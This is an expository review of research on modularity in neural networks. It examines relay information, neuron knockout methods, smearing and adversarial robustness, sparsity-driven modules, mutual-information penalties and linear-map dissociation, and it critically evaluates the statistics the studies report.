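Neurons can carry information that the network doesn't need from them. Saha and colleagues found this in ten recurrent networks of 256 tanh neurons each. Each network received noisy evidence about motion and colour, plus a cue for which of the two to report, and answered correctly about 87% of the time. Linear regression found a single direction in the activations that predicted the strength of the motion with an R² of 0.77, where 1 would be perfect. Another direction predicted the cue almost perfectly. When Saha and colleagues removed the activity along one such direction at every time step, accuracy changed by less than 0.5%.

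The network needs the cue, but it receives it as an input at every step, so it can do without one stored copy. The evidence about motion was spread over more directions. When Saha and colleagues removed a set of 15 directions chosen for the motion task, accuracy on motion fell by about 39% and accuracy on colour by less than 4%.

Knockout can also be misleading. Suppose two neurons are both 1 for a 3 and 0 for any other digit, and the network outputs 3 if their sum exceeds 0.5. Disabling either neuron doesn't change the output, although each carries all the information. If the threshold is 1.5 instead, disabling either one makes the network miss every 3. The relay information of each neuron is zero in both cases.

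A neuron can affect the output even if it carries no information. For example, a neuron that is always at 0.9 carries no information about the digit, but if its weight to the output for 3s is 0.5, it adds 0.45 to that output's sum for every image. The other weights have adapted to this, so disabling the neuron makes the network answer 3 less often. Hintze and Adami likewise warn that a neuron with no function can disturb the output when noise perturbs it.

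### Ways to disable a neuron

Hintze and Adami knocked out a neuron by setting its activation to 0, which has the same effect as deleting the neuron along with its weights. They also considered other kinds of knockout. Replacing the activation with random numbers requires choosing a distribution and a range, and the random values still travel through the network, so the neuron isn't really disabled. Fixing the activation at 1 or −1 has no effect on a neuron that is already constant at that value, but may have a large effect on one constant at the other extreme.

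Zero is a neutral value only if the neuron's activation is normally around zero. A tanh neuron's activation may nearly always be close to −1 or 1, in which case zeroing it gives the output layer a value it never received in training. Two common alternatives are to use the neuron's mean activation and to use its activation for a randomly chosen image (resampling).

The neuron in the earlier binning example had activations of around 0.9 for two images of a 3 and around −0.9 for eight images of other digits. The table shows how far each method moves the neuron's activation on average.

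| Replacement | Average change for other digits | Average change for 3s |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Mean of the ten images (−0.54) | 0.36 | 1.46 |
| Value from a random image | 0.39 | 1.46 |

Zeroing disturbs all the images about equally, while mean replacement and resampling mostly disturb the 3s, the images that this neuron distinguishes. These two methods also leave a constant neuron unchanged. Mean replacement still uses a value that the neuron never takes (−0.54). Resampling avoids this but requires averaging over many draws.

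Zeroing a neuron is therefore a reasonable way to test what happens if it is deleted, but a less suitable way to test whether the network uses the neuron's information, because some of the damage may come from shifting the average input to the output layer.

### Does relay information predict the damage?

Hintze and Adami compared the relay information of sets of neurons with the effect of disabling them. Large sets tend both to relay more information and to do more damage when disabled, so the two could be correlated only because of set size. To separate these influences, they fitted a linear regression for each digit $i$:

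$$K=\beta_0+\beta_1|Y_R|+\beta_2 I_R(i)+\varepsilon$$

Here $K$ is the knockout effect, $|Y_R|$ is the number of neurons in the set, and $\varepsilon$ is the error. They report that relay information explains more than 75% of the variance ($r^2$) in the knockout effect for the composite network and more than 45% for the full network. They also conclude that relay information has a significantly stronger influence than set size, with an F statistic above 150,000.

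The F statistic overstates the evidence. For a regression with two predictors and $n$ observations, the usual formula is

$$F=\frac{r^2/2}{(1-r^2)/(n-3)}$$

If Hintze and Adami used this formula, an $r^2$ of 0.45 and an F of 150,000 would require about 367,000 sets. They don't state how many they used, but all the sets come from the same 20 neurons. Each set differs from 20 others by a single neuron, whereas the F test assumes independent errors. If the data were worth only 20 independent observations, an $r^2$ of 0.45 would give an F of about 7, which would still be significant but would be much weaker evidence, and would describe only one network.

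The two coefficients are also hard to compare because set size ranges from 1 to 20 neurons, while the relay information about one digit never exceeds about 0.47 bits. If both had the same influence over their full ranges, the coefficient for relay information would be about 40 times as large. The comparison is fair only if the variables are on a common scale, and Hintze and Adami don't say whether they standardised them. If the $r^2$ values come from the joint regression, they also include the variance explained by set size.

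Some relation between the two quantities is unavoidable. After a knockout of $Y_R$, the network's new answer $X'_{out}$ can depend only on the remainder $Y_0$. If the network was always right before the knockout, the uncertainty about the digit given its new answer is

$$H(X_{in}\mid X'_{out})\ \ge\ H(X_{in}\mid Y_0)=I_R$$

So the knockout loses at least as many bits as the set's relay information, apart from binning errors. Relay information is the loss that would remain if an ideal decoder replaced the output layer and used all the information in the remainder. The real output layer has fixed weights and may lose much more, as in the example with a threshold of 1.5.

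This could help explain why the relation was weaker in the full network, where the remainder often contains information that the fixed weights can't use. Hintze and Adami similarly attribute the weaker relation to information being distributed over many neurons. Safaai and colleagues found the same limitation in convolutional networks, where the peers of a disabled channel could often replace it, but only with newly fitted weights.

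### Inside the full network

In the full network, Hintze and Adami found relay information about each digit scattered across the hidden layer without any clear structure, and no sign of the neat pairs seen in the composite network. Any modules would overlap heavily. Many neurons that scored highly as relays were not essential, which suggests that other neurons held the same information.

Twenty neurons are enough for separate modules, since the composite network has the same number and gives each digit its own pair. Joint training doesn't tend to produce that arrangement. Hintze and Adami attribute this to backpropagation, which adjusts all the weights together and so uses all of them for the task.

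The actual amount of overlap remains uncertain. The running sum behind these scores depends on the order of removal, so redundancy can make the plot look less orderly than the network is. Hintze and Adami also tested only one combination of optimiser, loss function and activation function, and they expect such choices to affect how information is distributed.

The knockout tests don't settle whether ordinarily trained networks have modules either. Hintze and Adami report that disabling the neurons with high relay information about a digit destroys the network's ability to recognise it, but they don't report how well the network still recognises the other nine. A test of double dissociation would need both results, because disabling most of the layer would also make the network miss that digit.

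### Evolved networks and dropout

Functions seem to be more separate in networks evolved with a genetic algorithm, which changes some weights at random and keeps the networks that perform best. Sardar and colleagues report that networks trained this way were less smeared and more robust to noise than networks trained by backpropagation in earlier studies by Hintze's group. They give no figures for the comparison, and at least one of those studies used recurrent networks, so the difference may not be the same for a digit network with one hidden layer.

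Sardar and colleagues ran their own experiment to test whether dropout affects smearing. Dropout silences hidden neurons at random during training, so the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them. They trained 100 networks at each of several dropout rates. Each network had 20 tanh neurons in its hidden layer and was trained until it reached at least 96% accuracy on MNIST.

They then tested how easily small changes to an image could fool each network, using the fast gradient sign method:

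$$x'=x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $L$ is the network's error, and $\epsilon$ is the amount by which each pixel changes. The method moves every pixel in the direction that increases the error. A network's robustness was its average accuracy on the 10,000 test images at seven values of $\epsilon$ from 0 to 0.3, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

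Dropout rates of about 0.035 to 0.05 made the networks slightly more robust, while higher rates made them less robust. Dropout also increased smearing over a wide range of rates. Across all the networks, the less smeared ones were more robust ($p<10^{-10}$). Sardar and colleagues conclude that reducing smearing would be better than relying on dropout.

The p-value makes this correlation look like stronger support for that conclusion than it is. The correlation combines networks from all dropout rates, and higher rates could both increase smearing and reduce robustness without one causing the other. Comparing only networks with the same dropout rate would remove this problem.

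Sardar and colleagues don't report the size of the correlation between smearing and robustness, but another result in the study allows a rough estimate. For the same networks, they report a correlation of 0.08 with a p-value of 0.003, which implies a sample of about 1,400. In a sample of that size, a correlation of only about −0.17 would give a p-value of $10^{-10}$ and account for about 3% of the variance in robustness. The actual correlation may be stronger, since they report only an upper limit for its p-value.

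The correlation of 0.08 was between smearing and a measure of overlap in the weights. For each digit, Sardar and colleagues estimated how sharply the error curves as each weight changes, which indicates how much the weight matters for that digit. They then calculated how similar these estimates were across the ten digits. A high similarity means the same weights matter for many digits.

Dropout reduced this overlap in the weights even though it increased smearing in the neurons. Networks with more overlap in their weights were more robust, with a correlation of 0.42. So whether separating functions appears to help robustness depends on whether one measures the separation in neurons or in weights. Sardar and colleagues consider smearing the better predictor of robustness, but the figures they report don't establish this. They acknowledge that they studied only one dataset and one simple architecture.

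### Sparse training on several tasks

Backpropagation can produce specialised parts if training also penalises unnecessary connections. In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained networks with three hidden layers of 300 ReLU neurons to perform five calculations on the same two seven-bit numbers: $a+b$, $ab$, $a^2$, $b^2$ and $a(a+b)$. They penalised the absolute size of the weights, which pushes many of them to almost exactly zero. They ran each condition 30 times.

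Their modules are sets of weights, which they find as follows:

1. Set one weight to zero and measure the average squared change in the output for each calculation. Restore the weight and repeat for every other weight.
2. For each calculation and each layer, select the quarter of the weights with the largest effects, leaving out any whose effect is practically zero.
3. Set all the other weights to zero at once, and measure how well the remaining network performs each of the five calculations.

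Step 3 is the reverse of a knockout. It disables everything except the module, so it tests whether the module is sufficient for its function rather than whether it is necessary. When Shi and colleagues kept only the weights they had selected for one calculation, the network could still largely do that calculation but did worse on the others.

They also measured how much each selected weight's effects were concentrated on a single calculation. For weights leading into the last hidden layer, the median score after 5,000 passes through the data was 0.277 without the penalty, 0.481 with a penalty strength of 1, and 0.883 with a strength of 5. The weights into the first hidden layer remained much less specialised. When they penalised squared weights instead, the modules were larger and less selective, which agrees with Qian and colleagues' finding that this ordinary penalty didn't create separate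 channels.

Two calculations can use separate weights but share neurons. A neuron in an early layer, for example, may have one outgoing weight that serves addition and another that serves multiplication. In the last hidden layer, however, an incoming weight can affect the outputs only through the neuron it feeds. If that neuron served several calculations, so would the weight. The high score therefore suggests that the most important neurons in this layer mostly served one calculation each. A search based on relay information should be able to find such modules, although the estimates would be difficult to make with 300 neurons.

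Shi and colleagues also tested the modules in new combinations. They fed the output of the addition module into the multiplication module to calculate $a(a+b)$. In another arrangement, they calculated $a^2$ and $ab$ separately and then added them. Both arrangements gave good results without retraining, and with penalty strengths of 5 and 10 they matched or exceeded the original network's accuracy on this calculation. This is strong evidence that the modules perform the functions attributed to them.

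The method also worked on a very small transformer and on a version of the task with pairs of MNIST digits as inputs. But Shi and colleagues acknowledge that zeroing one weight at a time can miss redundant pathways and effects that depend on several weights. Disabling one neuron at a time has the same weakness. They also chose the five functions in advance, and each function had its own outputs.

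### Minimising information between groups

Training can also target the information between neurons directly. Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025), in *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, did this in the recurrent networks whose two groups community detection largely recovered. They divided each network into halves before training and penalised any mutual information between the halves. The total loss was

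$$L=L_{task}+\lambda_{reg}L_{reg}+\lambda_I\hat I$$

where $L_{reg}$ penalises large weights, $\hat I$ is the estimated information between the halves, and the two $\lambda$ values set the strength of the penalties. A second neural network estimated the information and received 20 updates for every update of the main network.

In one task, the network had to remember two independent bits, each switched on or off by brief pulses. All 20 networks trained with the information penalty succeeded, as did all 20 trained without it. To measure specialisation, Tomoda and colleagues compared how strongly the activity of each half of the network correlated with each output. On their scale from 0 to 1, the average separation was 0.623 with the penalty and 0.072 without it.

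The results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.316 for the networks trained with the penalty. In 10 of the 20 runs, the connections didn't form clear modules. In the example Tomoda and colleagues show, one half handled both bits and the other had lost most of its connections. A half like this satisfies the penalty as well as a specialised one does, because its remaining activity is noise and shares almost no information with the other half.

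Low mutual information between two groups therefore doesn't show that each has its own function. It doesn't rule out joint functions either, since two independent neurons can together encode a bit as their XOR. Tomoda and colleagues measured correlations and weights but didn't disable either half. A knockout test would show whether both halves are specialised or only one is active.

In a second task, the networks separated two mixed chaotic signals. The penalty on large weights made little difference to the modularity of the neurons' activity, which was 0.375 with the penalty and 0.380 without. But removing the penalty reduced the modularity of the connections from 0.088 to 0.013. Information minimisation was therefore enough to separate the activity, but the separation of the connections depended mostly on the weight penalty.

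### Modules along other directions

The search for relay information takes individual neurons as its units, so it can't separate functions like those in the earlier example, which depend on the sum and the difference of two activations. To see the effect on the scores, suppose a network has to output two independent bits, $u$ and $v$, each either −1 or 1, and its two hidden neurons have the activations

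$$a=\frac{u+v}{2},\qquad b=\frac{u-v}{2}$$

One output reads $a+b$, which equals $u$, and the other reads $a-b$, which equals $v$. Each neuron alone provides 0.5 bits about each output bit, so both neurons appear to serve both functions. If the search removes $a$ first for both functions, the running sums are 0.5 bits for $a$ and 1 bit for $b$, and smearing is 1.5 bits. If a researcher measures $a+b$ and $a-b$ in the same network instead of $a$ and $b$, each carries one function completely and smearing is zero.

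Saha and colleagues test for this with an adjustable linear map $Q$. They multiply the activations by $Q$, set some of the resulting coordinates to zero, convert the rest back to activations with $Q^{-1}$, and let the network continue. Their index of double dissociation is the smaller of the accuracy losses on the two targeted tasks minus the larger of the losses on the tasks that should have been spared, or zero if the difference is negative. For example, if the targeted tasks lose 50% and 40% and the spared tasks lose 5% and 10%, the index is 0.30.

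In the tanh networks described earlier, this index rose from 0.00 for sets of neurons to 0.47 for general linear maps. Searching for a better assignment of neurons raised the score for sets of neurons only to 0.08. The 0.47 is the best result across all the settings tried, so it may be somewhat optimistic.

A flexible map might create a separation that isn't in the network. Saha and colleagues tested for this in the networks that judged motion and colour, where learned maps gave an average index of 0.261. Random maps that stretched the activations by the same amounts gave 0.0009, and maps trained on shuffled targets gave 0.010. The method also found almost no separation between tasks that share much of their computation, where the tanh networks scored at most 0.002 even with the best settings. These controls are good evidence that the separation was already in the networks.

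Hintze and Adami's result for the full network therefore rules out, at most, separate modules made of individual neurons. The same limitation applies to smearing, essentiality and any other score calculated one neuron at a time. A researcher could calculate relay information for the coordinates of $Q$ instead of for neurons, but would have to search for the right map as well as the right set. This search would need controls such as shuffled targets, because it is flexible enough to fit noise.

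### Deeper networks and language models

The two 2023 studies apply relay information only to MNIST networks with a single hidden layer. Hintze and Adami leave recurrent, convolutional and generative networks to future work. Shi et al. and Saha et al. study larger networks, but with other measures.

Saha and colleagues examined how image models represent content (the objects and layout) and style (the colours and textures). They searched for the most similar images using either the part of the activations meant for content or the part meant for style. In one model, Swin-Base, searches using the content part returned 5.3 times as many content matches as searches using the style part, which returned 16.1 times as many style matches. When each part was a set of neurons, the ratios were only about 1.0 and 1.1. The pattern was similar for meaning and grammar in language models. However, Saha and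 colleagues measured only which images or sentences lay close together and did not test whether removing one part would harm the model's performance.

Applying relay information to such models would require changes to the method. The simplified formula assumes that the hidden layer determines the output. In a transformer, residual connections carry information around each layer, so the neurons inside one layer don't determine the output. The term $I(X_{in};X_{out}\mid Y)$ is then nonzero, even without binning. In a recurrent network, the researcher must also choose the time step at which to measure the neurons.

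Language models have no short list of classes like the ten digits, so a researcher would have to choose a question, such as whether the next word is a verb, and find enough text to answer it. Counting activation patterns would also fail in layers with thousands of neurons.
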